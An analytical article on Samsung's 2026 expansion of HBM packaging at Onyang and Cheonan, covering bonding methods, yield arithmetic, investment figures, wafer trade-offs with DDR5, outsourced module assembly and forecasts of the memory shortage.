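The test machines that Samsung is sending to the Philippines come from Onyang, one of its two packaging sites in South Korea. The other is in neighbouring Cheonan, about 85 km south of Seoul. In *'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드* ("From 'general-purpose assembly' to 'heart of AI memory'"), 이 (2026) reports that Cheonan handles the advanced processes, while Onyang has mostly older lines and has assembled and tested ordinary memory for 35 years. Samsung now plans to use both sites mainly for HBM.

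### Building an HBM stack

An HBM stack has several DRAM dies, called core dies, on top of a base die. The core dies store data, and the base die transfers it to and from the AI processor. Samsung makes the core dies in its memory fabs and the base dies in its foundry, which manufactures logic chips (Financial News, 2026). A typical stack of HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, has 12 core dies.

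The core dies need vertical wiring through the silicon, called through-silicon vias. While the wafer is still whole, machines etch thousands of holes a few micrometres wide into each die, line them with insulation and fill them with copper. At this stage the copper columns end partway through the wafer, which is about 775 micrometres thick.

A grinder then thins the wafer from the back until the columns are exposed. A temporary carrier supports the wafer during grinding, because silicon a few tens of micrometres thick bends and cracks easily. The dies have to be this thin because an HBM4 stack must fit within about 775 micrometres, the thickness of a wafer before grinding. In a stack of thirteen dies, that leaves about 60 micrometres for each die and its joint. Machines then add contacts to the back of the wafer so that each die can connect to the ones above and below it. Testers probe the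 dies, and only those that pass go into stacks.

Samsung joins the dies by thermocompression bonding. Each core die has tiny solder bumps on one face, covered by a thin non-conductive film. A machine lines up the die with the one below and presses it down with a heated head. The solder melts and forms the joints, while the film softens, flows around them and hardens. The machine repeats this for every layer.

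The film also fills the gaps between the dies. An air gap would trap heat, and unsupported joints could crack as the silicon and solder expand by different amounts. SK hynix instead melts the solder joints in an oven and then forces liquid resin between all the layers at once.

After the stack is sealed in resin, testers check it through the base die at full speed and high temperature. Stacks that pass go to the company that mounts them beside the processor. For Nvidia's AI chips, that company is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 온양서 '패키징 승부수'* ("Samsung bets on packaging at Onyang"). Thorough testing matters because a fault that appears only after mounting can waste an expensive processor as well as the memory.

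### Where the losses occur

Every step can ruin dies. A via may not fill completely, a thinned die may crack or warp, a solder joint may miss its contact, and the film may leave a bubble. Some dies pass the first test but fail after the heat and pressure of bonding.

Bonding losses multiply with the number of layers. Suppose each bond succeeds 99% of the time and one bad bond ruins the stack. For 12 core dies, the share of good stacks is:

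0.99¹² ≈ 0.886, or about 89%.

If 99% of bonds succeed, about 89% of stacks with 12 core dies would be good. The 11 failures in every 100 stacks would waste 132 core dies, nearly all of them in working order. With 98% success per bond, only 78% of the stacks would be good. For stacks of 16 core dies, the figure would be 85% even with 99% success per bond. If 1% of the core dies also have hidden faults when they enter a 12-layer stack, the 89% falls to about 79%.

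Manufacturers recover some stacks by building in spare vias to replace broken ones, but they can't practically take a sealed stack apart. A PC module is easier to repair. If one of its eight DRAM packages is faulty, a technician can unsolder it and fit another.

Samsung's HBM4 yield was below 60% when mass production began in February and had approached 80% by August, according to unnamed sources in a Seoul Economic Daily report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026). TrendForce doesn't specify whether "yield" means the share of good DRAM dies or of good finished stacks. If it means finished 12-layer stacks and all the losses came from bonding, the success rate per bond rose from about 95.8% to 98.2%.

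Yield losses are more likely to come from the core dies or the stacking than from the base die. On its October earnings call, Samsung said the base die's yield was the highest its foundry had ever achieved so early in mass production, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* ("Samsung: next year's HBM sold out") (권, 2026).

If the reported figures describe finished stacks, the yield improvement gave Samsung about a third more HBM to sell from the same number of dies and the same floor space. It may have added more HBM in 2026 than the lines Samsung was converting.

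### Joining copper directly to copper

Thermocompression becomes harder as stacks grow taller, because each solder joint and its film add height and the dies have to be thinner to make room. Cooling is also a problem, because heat from the base die has to pass through every layer to reach the cooler above the stack. Hot DRAM cells lose their charge faster and need more frequent refreshing, which leaves less time for reading and writing data. The packages on a DDR5 module sit side by side, with air flowing over them.

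Hybrid bonding removes both the solder and the film. Each die has copper contacts set into an insulating layer, and machines polish this surface until it is almost perfectly flat. When two dies touch, the insulating layers stick together. Heating then makes the copper expand, and the facing contacts fuse. The joint has practically no gap, so the stack is shorter and heat passes through it more easily. The contacts can also be much closer together than solder bumps, which need spacing of tens of micrometres because molten solder from one bump could otherwise touch the next.

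But hybrid bonding tolerates almost no dirt. A speck of dust that the film would have flowed around can hold two hard, flat surfaces apart and spoil many contacts at once. Manufacturers need cleaner rooms, extra polishing and new machines. Switching could lower yields at first, even if it eventually allows taller stacks.

Samsung is developing both methods for future products. 박 describes two of its general chip-stacking designs, Cube-T with thermocompression and Cube-H with hybrid bonding, and reports that Cube-H reduces the spacing between connections to 6 micrometres or less, though that figure may not apply to HBM. Samsung is also researching hybrid bonding at a packaging laboratory in Yokohama, Japan. In March 2026, Wang's *At Cheonan, Samsung is rewriting HBM's bonding playbook* reported that the company was preparing Cheonan for the next generation of bonding while expanding HBM packaging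 there. Some of the space that Samsung is clearing may therefore go to equipment that it doesn't yet use in volume.

### Does HBM packaging have to stay in-house?

The usual explanation for Samsung's division of work is that modules need only ordinary board assembly, while HBM needs heat control and vertical packaging that Samsung has to do itself. HBM is indeed harder to package, since few companies can stack 12 thinned dies and have most of the stacks work.

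Difficulty alone doesn't explain why Samsung would keep the work, since companies such as Nvidia outsource another very difficult step, mounting HBM beside processors, to TSMC. Doing everything in-house hasn't always helped Samsung, either. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, notes that up to HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, Samsung lagged behind rivals that relied more on outside partners.

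Samsung argues that the in-house approach has become more useful. Financial News quotes a company representative, Koo, as saying that its memory and foundry teams can work together on speed, power, heat and yield from the design stage, and so reach mass production sooner. This is a sales argument, but it is plausible for HBM4, whose base die uses an advanced logic process that Samsung's foundry can supply. When a stack overheats or fails, the cause may be the core dies, the base die or the bonding. A company that handles all three can share its test data freely and change any of them.

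Cost is another reason. Samsung plans to spend 40 trillion won on equipment at Onyang, more than 1,500 times what Dreamtech said it would spend on its new module lines in India. Contractors of Dreamtech's size couldn't finance an HBM plant, even if they had the skills.

The explanation shows why Samsung would outsource modules before HBM, but it is less useful for estimating how much HBM the outsourcing makes possible. A machine that places chips on a circuit board can't stack thinned dies, and a room suitable for soldering boards may not be clean enough for HBM, so Samsung would have to refit the floor space freed by removing module lines. Packaging and testing lines are a closer match, so the DDR5 work leaving Onyang matters more for HBM than the extra soldering in India or Vietnam.

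Space at Onyang was already tight before the memory shortage. In 2024, Chiang and Li reported in *Samsung expands Suzhou packaging investments to bolster HBM competitiveness* that the site was at full capacity and that Samsung would use a new plant at Cheonan to expand HBM stacking.

### The conversion of Cheonan

Cheonan is already Samsung's main HBM packaging site. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, toured the HBM packaging line there in June 2026 and received briefings at two lines called C1 and C2, according to *JY Secures Key AI Memory for the '2,100 Trillion Won Market'* (Kim and Song, 2026).

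Some of Cheonan's additional HBM capacity comes from equipment used to package phone processors. *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM* (Tsai, 2026) reported that the site was gradually ending the packaging of Exynos chips, Samsung's own phone processors, and reusing the equipment for HBM. The report appeared on 15 September, a day before the first follow-ups to The Elec's story. Ubergizmo's account of "conventional" lines at Cheonan becoming HBM lines may partly refer to this change. Since Onyang has most of the older memory lines, Cheonan probably had little ordinary DDR5 work to give up.

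The largest known conversion at Cheonan dates from November 2024, when Samsung signed an agreement with the city and the surrounding province to reuse an underused LCD factory owned by Samsung Display, a sister company. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to expand chip packaging facilities for HBM* gives December 2027 as the completion date. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Build State-of-the-Art Semiconductor Facility in Cheonan* adds that Samsung would lease a building on a 280,000-square-metre site and install equipment from December 2024.

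Reusing the factory saves Samsung from constructing a building, but a display plant doesn't have the tools for stacking DRAM. The three-year schedule suggests how long it takes to equip an existing building for that work.

At the time of the agreement, Samsung was trying to catch up with SK hynix. The Korea Times reported that quality concerns had delayed Samsung's plans to supply HBM3E to Nvidia. Samsung therefore had a strong reason to expand HBM packaging about a year before PC memory ran short. The later outsourcing of DDR5 work continued a change already under way.

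### The new plant at Onyang

Samsung is clearing existing lines at Onyang and constructing a new building, Line 5. In *President Lee*, an account of Samsung's investment announcement on 2 July 2026, Kong and Kim report that the company plans to convert packaging plants that mainly handle general-purpose DRAM to focus on HBM. Their account, published two months before the September coverage, supports its central claim. They also mention "five HBM fab lines" at Onyang, but this is probably a mistranslation of "Line 5", since later reports describe a single new line.

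Line 5 will stack, bond and inspect the next generation of HBM, according to 박. It will have about 31,000 square metres of cleanroom on three floors. *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (Lee, 2026) reports that the line will increase the campus's total floor area from 270,000 to about 420,000 square metres and create around 700 jobs.

The project started close to the date TrendForce had reported in August. 정 (2026), in *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인* ("First step in Samsung's 113-trillion-won Asan investment"), writes that the city of Asan, where Onyang is located, completed the permits on 26 August and that construction began in September. The city says it cut the permit process from the usual ten months to three. Workers were already laying the foundations when Samsung held the official groundbreaking ceremony on 12 November.

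Reports since July have given very different costs for the expansion, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount (trillion won) | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | "Expansion" of Onyang, without a breakdown | Wang, July |
| 6 | Construction at Onyang | TrendForce, August, and Lee, November |
| 46 | Construction at Onyang plus 40 trillion won of equipment | Lee, November |
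| 56 | HBM packaging at Onyang and Cheonan | Kong and Kim, July |
| 60 | All of Samsung Electronics' planned investment in the surrounding Chungcheong region | Lee, November |

Lee's breakdown reconciles the two best-known figures. TrendForce's 6 trillion won (about $4.5 billion) covers only construction, while the 46 trillion won also includes equipment. The 56 trillion won figure is also consistent with Lee's breakdown. A second Financial News article, *Samsung's Lee Jae-yong Says It Is a "Time of Decision"* (2026), attributes it to a public presentation by the president of Samsung Display. Subtracting Onyang's 46 trillion won from that figure leaves about 10 trillion won for Cheonan.

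It is less clear what the 1.3 trillion won covers. Wang (2026) reported that figure in July, in *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October*, with a production date of May 2029. That date is close to the original schedule for Line 5, which Samsung now aims to open a year early, in June 2028, so Wang was almost certainly describing the same project. The lower figure may cover only a first phase of construction.

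The 40 trillion won probably pays for more than Line 5. It comes to almost 1.3 billion won (about $970,000) per square metre of new cleanroom, which is very high even for chipmaking. Lee writes that Samsung will install the equipment in stages, and some of it may go into the older buildings as DDR5 work moves out, so Line 5 is unlikely to reach full output as soon as it opens.

The schedule helps explain why Samsung wants its contractors to move quickly. Line 5 can't package HBM before June 2028, and the former display factory isn't due for completion until December 2027, so for most of 2027 Samsung's extra HBM capacity has to come from better yields and converted lines. The first machines moved from Onyang to SFA Semicon should be in production about 18 months before Line 5 opens.

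At the November ceremony, Samsung chairman Lee Jae-yong said that Onyang, once a site for assembling and testing conventional chips, "will become a leading hub for advanced HBM". His statement publicly confirms the Korean half of the reported plan, but his published remarks don't mention sending DDR5 work to contractors.

### A possible packaging plant in Gwangju

Samsung was also considering a plant to package advanced chips in Gwangju, in the south-west of the country, according to *Samsung Electronics considers building chip packaging plant, Economic Daily says* (2026), a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg carried on 9 June. The story originated in the Korea Economic Daily, which cited unnamed industry sources and expected an announcement on 29 June.

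Samsung announced an investment in Gwangju that day but did not specify a packaging plant. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a notice to investors, allocates 400 trillion won to Gwangju out of about 2,450 trillion won of spending in South Korea by 2040. It describes the Gwangju project only as an "advanced semiconductor cluster", but specifically lists an HBM plant for Onyang and Cheonan. The notice says the whole plan may change with market conditions. The cluster could well include packaging, but any plant there would come too late to relieve Onyang in 2027.

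### Samsung's HBM4 sales and customers

Samsung said on its October earnings call that it had sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027 at its target prices and that major customers were still asking for more, 권 reports. Its HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when it made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue. Samsung believes its share of the HBM market has caught up with its share of the whole DRAM market, a goal it had set for the second half of the year. It was still second in HBM, according to *삼성도 HBM 1년치 완판… 고성능 메모리 '초격차' 달린다* ("Samsung too sells out a year of HBM") (반, 2026).

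The American chip designer AMD is one of the main customers. Digital Today reports that the two companies signed a memorandum in March under which Samsung would be a primary supplier of HBM4 for AMD's MI455X AI processor. GMT8 Press, a little-known news site, reports that Samsung has also received HBM4 orders for Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of AI chips. A large Nvidia order would be especially important after the problems with HBM3E.

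But HBM brings in only a small part of Samsung's memory revenue. Kim and Song, citing industry sources, put total HBM4 sales from February to the end of June at about $1.2 billion. If about $1 billion of this came in the second quarter, tripling it gives $3 billion for the third quarter, and revenue from all generations of HBM would be around $5 billion. Samsung's memory revenue that quarter was 140.7 trillion won, or roughly $100 billion. The HBM estimate is crude because "more than three times" sets no upper limit, but even if HBM4 sales rose fivefold from $1.2 billion, HBM would make up only about a tenth of the total.

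Samsung therefore has a lot to lose if its output of ordinary memory falls. These totals help explain why the company would look for other places to package and assemble DDR5 instead of making less of it, though they don't show which product earns more per square metre of packaging space.

The next generation, HBM4E, is due to enter mass production in the first half of 2027, with output increasing in the second half. Samsung told investors that HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, have larger dies and need more steps to make their metal wiring. Fewer of these larger dies fit on each wafer, and a new packaging plant can't make up for that.

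## Whether module assembly is what limits supply

A production chain can deliver only as much as the stage with the least capacity allows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a memory maker can fabricate 80 million good DDR5 dies a month, package and test 100 million, and solder 120 million onto modules. It will sell 80 million chips' worth of modules a month, even if it doubles its soldering capacity.

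Suppose the same company gives some of its packaging space to HBM and can package only 60 million DDR5 dies a month. Unpackaged dies then pile up at 20 million a month. A contractor that packages those dies raises output by 20 million a month, but any capacity beyond that goes unused because the fabs don't make enough dies to fill it.

Samsung's outsourcing can therefore put more memory on the market only where dies or packaged chips would otherwise have waited for a machine.

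### Were the module lines full?

The evidence that module lines were full in 2026 is indirect. Samsung reportedly asked its contractors to expand faster, and Dreamtech and Hanyang Digitech invested in their lines, which companies rarely do when their machines are idle. But the contractors may equally have been preparing for chips that Samsung expected to make in 2027. The reports on the plan don't cover how heavily Samsung or its contractors were using their existing lines.

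There is reason to doubt that module assembly limited supply, because Samsung can sell its chips without mounting them itself. Companies such as Kingston buy packaged DRAM and make their own modules, and when chips are scarce, some of their lines probably have too little work. If Samsung had run out of assembly capacity, it could have sold more unmounted chips to these companies. Large server customers are a possible exception, since they test and approve particular modules and may not accept another company's product.

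Suppliers' inventories had also fallen, from around 17 weeks to four, according to Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), a blog post that relays TrendForce data. A long queue of packaged chips waiting for circuit boards would have raised inventories. But the figure dates from May and covers the whole industry, so it can't rule out a queue at Samsung in September. It may also leave out unpackaged dies.

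### Packaging and testing

The case for a shortage of packaging and testing capacity is stronger. According to the full headline of Hsiao's September article, HBM "crowds its back end", meaning packaging and testing. SK Securities had described the same pressure at Onyang two weeks earlier, as Shin reported. Borecraft's *Korea’s HBM bet is widening the squeeze into DDR4 and back-end test* also says the pressure had spread to packaging and final testing.

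Samsung is moving existing testers from Onyang, South Korea, to the Philippines, which does not add DDR5 testing capacity. The transfer may reduce it slightly at first, while the machines stand idle. SFA Semicon's own new testers will add capacity, but most of them arrive in 2027 or later.

The effect of the outsourcing depends on what Samsung would have done without it. If Samsung had expanded HBM at Onyang without moving the DDR5 work elsewhere, it would have packaged fewer DDR5 chips, and dies would have piled up. Outsourcing prevents that loss, but the gain over DDR5 supply before the reorganisation is much smaller and may be zero.

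Samsung's DRAM shipments grew by a single-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2026, and it expected growth of 15 to 20% in the fourth, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (2026) ("Samsung's 2027 HBM capacity sold out, DRAM supply expected to stay tight in 2028"). The expected jump could mean that contractors had begun to clear a backlog of dies waiting for assembly. But it could also come from new wafers or better HBM yields, and SFA Semicon's Korean plant was only due to start mass production in the fourth quarter.

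### Substrates and other parts

Every packaged DRAM chip needs its own substrate, so 50 million eight-chip modules need 400 million substrates. These became harder to get in late 2026. 박 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK하닉, 범용 메모리 기판값 올린다…낙수효과 확산* ("Samsung and SK hynix raise prices for general-purpose memory substrates") that Samsung agreed with its main suppliers to pay about 15% more for the substrates in PC and server DDR5, after increases averaging 10 to 15% in the first half of the year. Together, the increases total roughly 27 to 32%. SK hynix was still negotiating its second increase in December.

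Substrate makers usually have to accept lower prices as a product ages, because their designs follow common standards and they sell to only a few memory companies. In July, Samsung and SK hynix were pressing for price cuts in the second half of the year, while suppliers warned that high material costs were eroding their margins (Chen, 2026, *Samsung and SK Hynix seek substrate price cuts*). Within five months, Samsung had instead agreed to pay substrate makers more.

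Demand from data centres caused the substrate shortage as well as the DRAM shortage, because every extra chip for a server needs a substrate. But substrate makers had put their new capacity into larger, more profitable substrates for AI processors. An industry source told 박 that memory makers were now offering higher prices if suppliers would expand capacity and prevent supply interruptions.

Some suppliers are expanding. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix expansion puts Korea's chip supply chain to the test* that Daeduck Electronics plans to invest 497 billion won (about $350 million) in production facilities through 2027, its second large expansion of 2026. It is unclear how much of that will go to DDR5. I-Connect007 reported that in October Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a sister company of Samsung Electronics, signed a long-term contract worth 360.5 billion won (about $250 million)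 to supply memory substrates to a large company it didn't name.

A shortage of substrates could stop a packaging contractor from using its new machines, but the 15% increase in substrate prices, small compared with the rise in memory prices, suggests that substrates hadn't become the main limit by December. If Samsung had large numbers of dies waiting for substrates, it would gain by paying far more for them, although supply contracts and the small number of buyers may have held the price down.

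The reports on Samsung's plan don't mention a shortage of the module's other parts, such as power-management chips.

### How many wafers 50 million modules need

The number of wafers behind a production target follows from a short formula:

wafers = modules × chips per module ÷ good dies per wafer

Take the 50 million modules a year that Dreamtech reportedly wants to make at Noida. With eight chips per module and an illustrative 1,000 good dies per wafer:

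50,000,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000 = 400,000 wafers a year, or about 33,000 a month.

Micron's example die, which measures 7.5 by 5 mm, provides a check on the figure of 1,000 good dies per wafer. About 1,800 whole dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. If 85% of them worked, a wafer would yield about 1,500 good dies, and meeting the target would take about 22,000 wafers a month. Samsung's 16-gigabit dies may be larger than Micron's example, so 1,000 to 1,500 good dies per wafer is a reasonable range.

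The type of module makes a bigger difference. A 64-gigabyte server module built from 16-gigabit chips needs 32 chips for data and eight for error correction.

| 50 million modules a year of this type | Chips per module | Wafers a month at 1,000 good dies each | Wafers a month at 1,500 good dies each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 GB for PCs | 8 | 33,000 | 22,000 |
| 16 GB for servers | 10 | 42,000 | 28,000 |
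| 64 GB for servers | 40 | 167,000 | 111,000 |

A target counted in modules is therefore a poor measure of memory supply unless the company also gives each module's capacity. If Dreamtech's customers want large server modules, the plant could use five times as many wafers as it would for the same number of small PC modules.

Samsung's total DRAM capacity is hard to establish, but reported figures for two of its Pyeongtaek fabs, P3 and P4, allow a rough comparison. According to Borecraft, P3 is on course to reach 115,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and a new line at P4 should reach 100,000 to 120,000 by the first quarter of 2027. The 33,000 wafers would be about 15% of that combined output. Their share of Samsung's total would be lower, because the company also makes DRAM at Hwaseong.

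Samsung could therefore find enough wafers for Dreamtech's PC modules, but during a shortage it already has buyers for all its chips. Unless its fabs produce more, sending chips to Noida leaves less supply for other modules, loose-chip sales or HBM.

### How HBM competes with DDR5 for wafers

HBM needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same amount of memory, and the gap grows with each generation. Micron gave this figure at an annual chip conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

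The figure is close to what the older estimates imply. DRAMeXchange estimated in 2024 that HBM takes 1.6 times the wafer area of other DRAM. Dividing that by a yield of 55% gives 2.9. With a yield of 80%, which Samsung has reportedly approached with HBM4, the result is 2, so better yields should narrow the gap.

The larger dies of HBM4E and HBM5 have the opposite effect. Samsung said on its October earnings call that it would have to give up more conventional DRAM for each bit of these products (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*, "Samsung: memory shortage to continue in 2028").

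Suppose Samsung moves 30,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to HBM. At 1,000 good 16-gigabit dies per wafer, it loses 60 million gigabytes of DDR5 a month. If it gives up three gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM, it gains 20 million gigabytes of HBM. The lost DDR5 would have filled 45 million PC modules a year. That shift would leave Samsung with almost no additional chips for a contractor hoping to assemble 50 million modules.

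Samsung's expansion of HBM packaging in Korea could therefore work against its outsourcing of DDR5 module production overseas. More packaging capacity at Cheonan and Onyang is useful only if Samsung has more core dies to stack, and DDR5 output will fall unless those dies come from new fab lines. According to Borecraft, Samsung and SK hynix were directing up to 40% of their advanced wafer capacity to AI memory in spring 2026.

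### The claim that DDR5 had become more profitable

In late 2025 several outlets reported that Samsung was shifting its focus from HBM to DDR5. Han and Kuo, in *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits*, wrote that the company was reallocating capacity to DDR5 server modules and freeing about 80,000 DRAM wafers a month. That would be enough for about 120 million 16-gigabyte PC modules a year.

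Rising prices made the report believable. Zuhair's *Memory Shortages Are Actually So Terrible That Samsung Is Shifting HBM Production* reports that the price of a 64-gigabyte server module rose from about $265 in the third quarter of 2025 to $450 in the fourth. Zuhair put the gross margin on these modules at 75% and expected most of the extra output to go to AI data centres. Fan and Kuo's *Samsung regains DRAM leadership from DDR5 surge* reports that Samsung raised its contract prices for DDR5 modules by 60% in two months. TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3E by the first quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Electronics Q3 2025 Earnings*.

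The balance between DDR5 and HBM could change quickly. A 64-gigabyte server module contains 80 gigabytes of DRAM, including its error-correction chips, so Samsung received about $3.30 per gigabyte at the old price and $5.60 at the new one. At the three-to-one ratio, HBM would have had to sell for about $10 per gigabyte in the third quarter and $17 in the fourth to bring in as much money per wafer as DDR5. Matching DDR5's profit would have required an even higher price, because HBM costs more to package.

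TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* reported that Samsung's HBM profits were around 30% below SK hynix's. It also reported that Samsung had been cutting HBM3E prices to win market share and that buyers could expect another 30% cut in 2026.

But the reports were mainly about HBM3E and didn't describe a general retreat from HBM. TweakTown wrote that Samsung would move 30 to 40% of the capacity on its older 1a manufacturing process to the newer 1b and 1c processes. Samsung also uses 1c for its latest HBM. In October 2025 the company had said it would significantly expand HBM production, according to The Star's *Samsung beefs up advanced chip output* (2025). Samsung could wind down HBM3E, make more DDR5 and prepare for HBM4 at the same time.

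Both products became more expensive in 2026. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter alone, according to TrendForce data relayed by Borecraft. In July, *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) argued that expensive DDR5 was giving SK hynix leverage to charge more for HBM4, since the company has no need to sell HBM cheaply when it can earn as much from ordinary memory.

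Samsung then sold its 2027 HBM at the prices it wanted. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) says that by December Samsung was reportedly raising DRAM prices by around 20% for the fourth quarter, with HBM and server DRAM leading the increase. The predicted collapse in HBM prices doesn't appear to have happened, at least for the new generation. It is unclear whether Samsung moved all 80,000 wafers.

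High DDR5 prices also make outsourcing worthwhile. If margins are anywhere near 75%, Samsung loses far more on each good die it can't package than it would pay a contractor to package it.

### When more wafers arrive

The earliest addition is at Hwaseong, where Chen expected general-purpose DRAM capacity to rise by about 15% by the end of 2026. If that percentage applies to all of Samsung's general-purpose DRAM, and the company was using a hypothetical 220,000 or so wafers a month for it, the increase would be about 33,000 wafers a month, which would match the 50 million PC modules almost exactly. In that case, Samsung could need substantially more assembly capacity in 2027 even if its module lines weren't full in 2026.

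TrendForce describes the work at Hwaseong as an expansion of "end-fab" capacity, meaning the last steps of wafer processing, in previously idle cleanroom space. If those steps were the slowest part of the fab, new machines there would raise output quickly, because partly finished wafers would already be waiting. Chips from new wafers started at the end of December would probably reach module makers between late March and early July 2027.

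The next addition is the new line at Pyeongtaek P4, but Samsung is building it for HBM. Its 1c process can also make DDR5, so Samsung could shift some output to DDR5 later. Borecraft says HBM has priority there through 2027. P4 can still help DDR5 buyers indirectly if it makes core dies that Samsung would otherwise make on older lines.

P5, the next fab complex at Pyeongtaek, is much larger than P4. Samsung has applied to build its two halves, P5-1 and P5-2, with up to six cleanrooms, compared with four at P4. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, puts the combined investment above 160 trillion won (about $110 billion) and the eventual output at around 600,000 wafers a month. That output includes flash memory and logic chips as well as DRAM. Mass production at P5-1 is expected in late 2028, according to the post.

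Samsung has discussed bringing the first production machines into P5-1 in May or June 2027 instead of July or August, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* ("Samsung speeds up Pyeongtaek P5"). On 7 December a supplier disclosed a 96.5 billion won equipment contract with Samsung. Analysts believe it covers the system that pipes chemicals to the machines. Chipmakers usually order such systems before the main production equipment.

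Even if Samsung gains those two months, P5-1 will probably add little to supply before late 2028. The company has to install and adjust hundreds of machines, run test wafers and raise the yield before it can sell chips in volume. P5-2 will use the same design, which should shorten the engineering work and customer approvals, but TrendForce gives 2030 as the target for completing the complex.

### How long the shortage may last

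During 2026, Samsung extended its forecast of how long supply would stay tight. On its July earnings call, it said a significant increase in supply was unlikely before 2028 because the industry needs more than three and a half years to go from starting a fab to producing wafers, as the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics* reported. It added that demand it couldn't meet in 2026 would carry over into 2027. In October, it said supply would remain tight in 2028 too, citing several market research firms. It expected the industry to invest much more in 2027 but thought the money would add little to output in 2028.

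TweakTown's *Memory shortages will get only worse in 2027 and 2028, warns Samsung* quotes a Samsung executive as saying in July that "any increase in incremental supply through 2028" was unlikely. That wording is almost certainly too strong, because Samsung was already expanding at Hwaseong and later forecast double-digit growth in shipments for a single quarter. The Asia Business Daily's version, that a "significant" increase was unlikely, fits the company's actions better.

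Other forecasts of when the shortage will ease range from late 2027 to the middle of the 2030s. In March, S&P Global (2026) expected new memory capacity to add significant supply from 2027. Micron predicted in June that the shortage would last through 2027, according to 권 (2026) in *AI 메모리 시장 '공급자 우위' 재확인…“2027년에도 부족”* ("AI memory remains a seller's market"). TweakTown reports that a former Samsung executive expects some easing by late 2027 as Chinese production grows, while the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese module maker, thinks the shortage could last a decade.

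| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P Global | March 2026 | Significant new volumes from 2027 |
| Micron | June 2026 | Shortage through 2027 |
| Samsung | July 2026 | No significant increase in supply before 2028 |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Supply still tight in 2028 |
| Former Samsung executive | 2026 | Easing by late 2027 |
| ADATA's chairman | 2026 | Shortage could last a decade |

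S&P Global and Samsung disagree less than their different dates imply. Hwaseong and P4 will add output in 2027, as will plants that SK hynix and Micron plan to open that year. Buyers will still face a shortage if demand grows as fast as supply, or if most of the new wafers are used for HBM.

Customers who expect a long shortage have more reason to sign multi-year contracts at high prices, which benefits Samsung. 권 reports that by October it had completed such contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. But the construction schedule supports Samsung's argument about supply, because a fab that receives its first machines in mid-2027 can't relieve a shortage that year.

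The forecast of relief by late 2027 depends heavily on China. CXMT, the main Chinese DRAM maker, doesn't need to wait for Samsung's fabs. Wang reported that CXMT had become a DDR5 customer of the Korean substrate maker Haesung DS, which suggests that CXMT is increasing production but is weak evidence for a worldwide recovery. CXMT would also be competing with Samsung's suppliers for substrates while they are scarce.

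Demand is harder to predict than construction. If AI companies cut their orders, the shortage could end before P5 produces any wafers, and memory makers could shift wafer capacity from HBM back to DDR5. Large numbers of additional DDR5 dies would reach the packaging lines within a few months, and assembly capacity could briefly limit supply.

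## Whether PC buyers benefit

The outsourcing will benefit PC buyers only if Samsung supplies more memory for PCs than it otherwise would, or charges less for it. Buyers could benefit even if prices rise, as long as prices would have risen faster without the contractors. More assembly capacity doesn't guarantee that PC buyers will benefit, because Samsung chooses who gets its modules and data centre operators want them too.

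### The case for a benefit

Paulo Montenegro, who described the plan in Ubergizmo as a shield for the PC market, doesn't expect prices to fall, but he thinks the plan will make it harder for them to rise because DDR5 supply will be able to follow demand. When PC makers order more memory, Samsung can have its contractors build the modules without giving up space it needs for HBM.

TrendForce provides some independent support for this argument. In October it listed packaging and test capacity among the reasons server memory supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). If server modules are waiting for testers, the contractors' machines will help Samsung finish more of them, and server companies may then compete less fiercely for the chips that PC makers want. But TrendForce also blamed component shortages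 and limits in the fabs, which the contractors can't fix.

The contractors' plans are large enough to matter to PC buyers. *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), by the research firm IDC, reports that 62.7 million PCs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 250 million a year. If Dreamtech reached its reported target of 50 million modules and each went into a different new PC, they would equip a fifth of a year's PCs. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that Samsung has enough chips and sends none of the modules to servers.

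Montenegro's argument also holds if the contractors don't increase the total supply of DDR5. PC buyers would still benefit if the outsourcing prevented supply from falling as Onyang switches to HBM. This benefit would be hard to confirm from price data, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the contractors.

### The case against

Koumpouras expects the move to further strain an already fragile PC hardware market, with DDR5 too expensive for many buyers. He says Samsung is outsourcing DDR5 production to devote its resources to HBM.

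Outsourcing the assembly doesn't take any chips away from PCs, but filling the new HBM lines could, if Samsung diverts wafers from DDR5.

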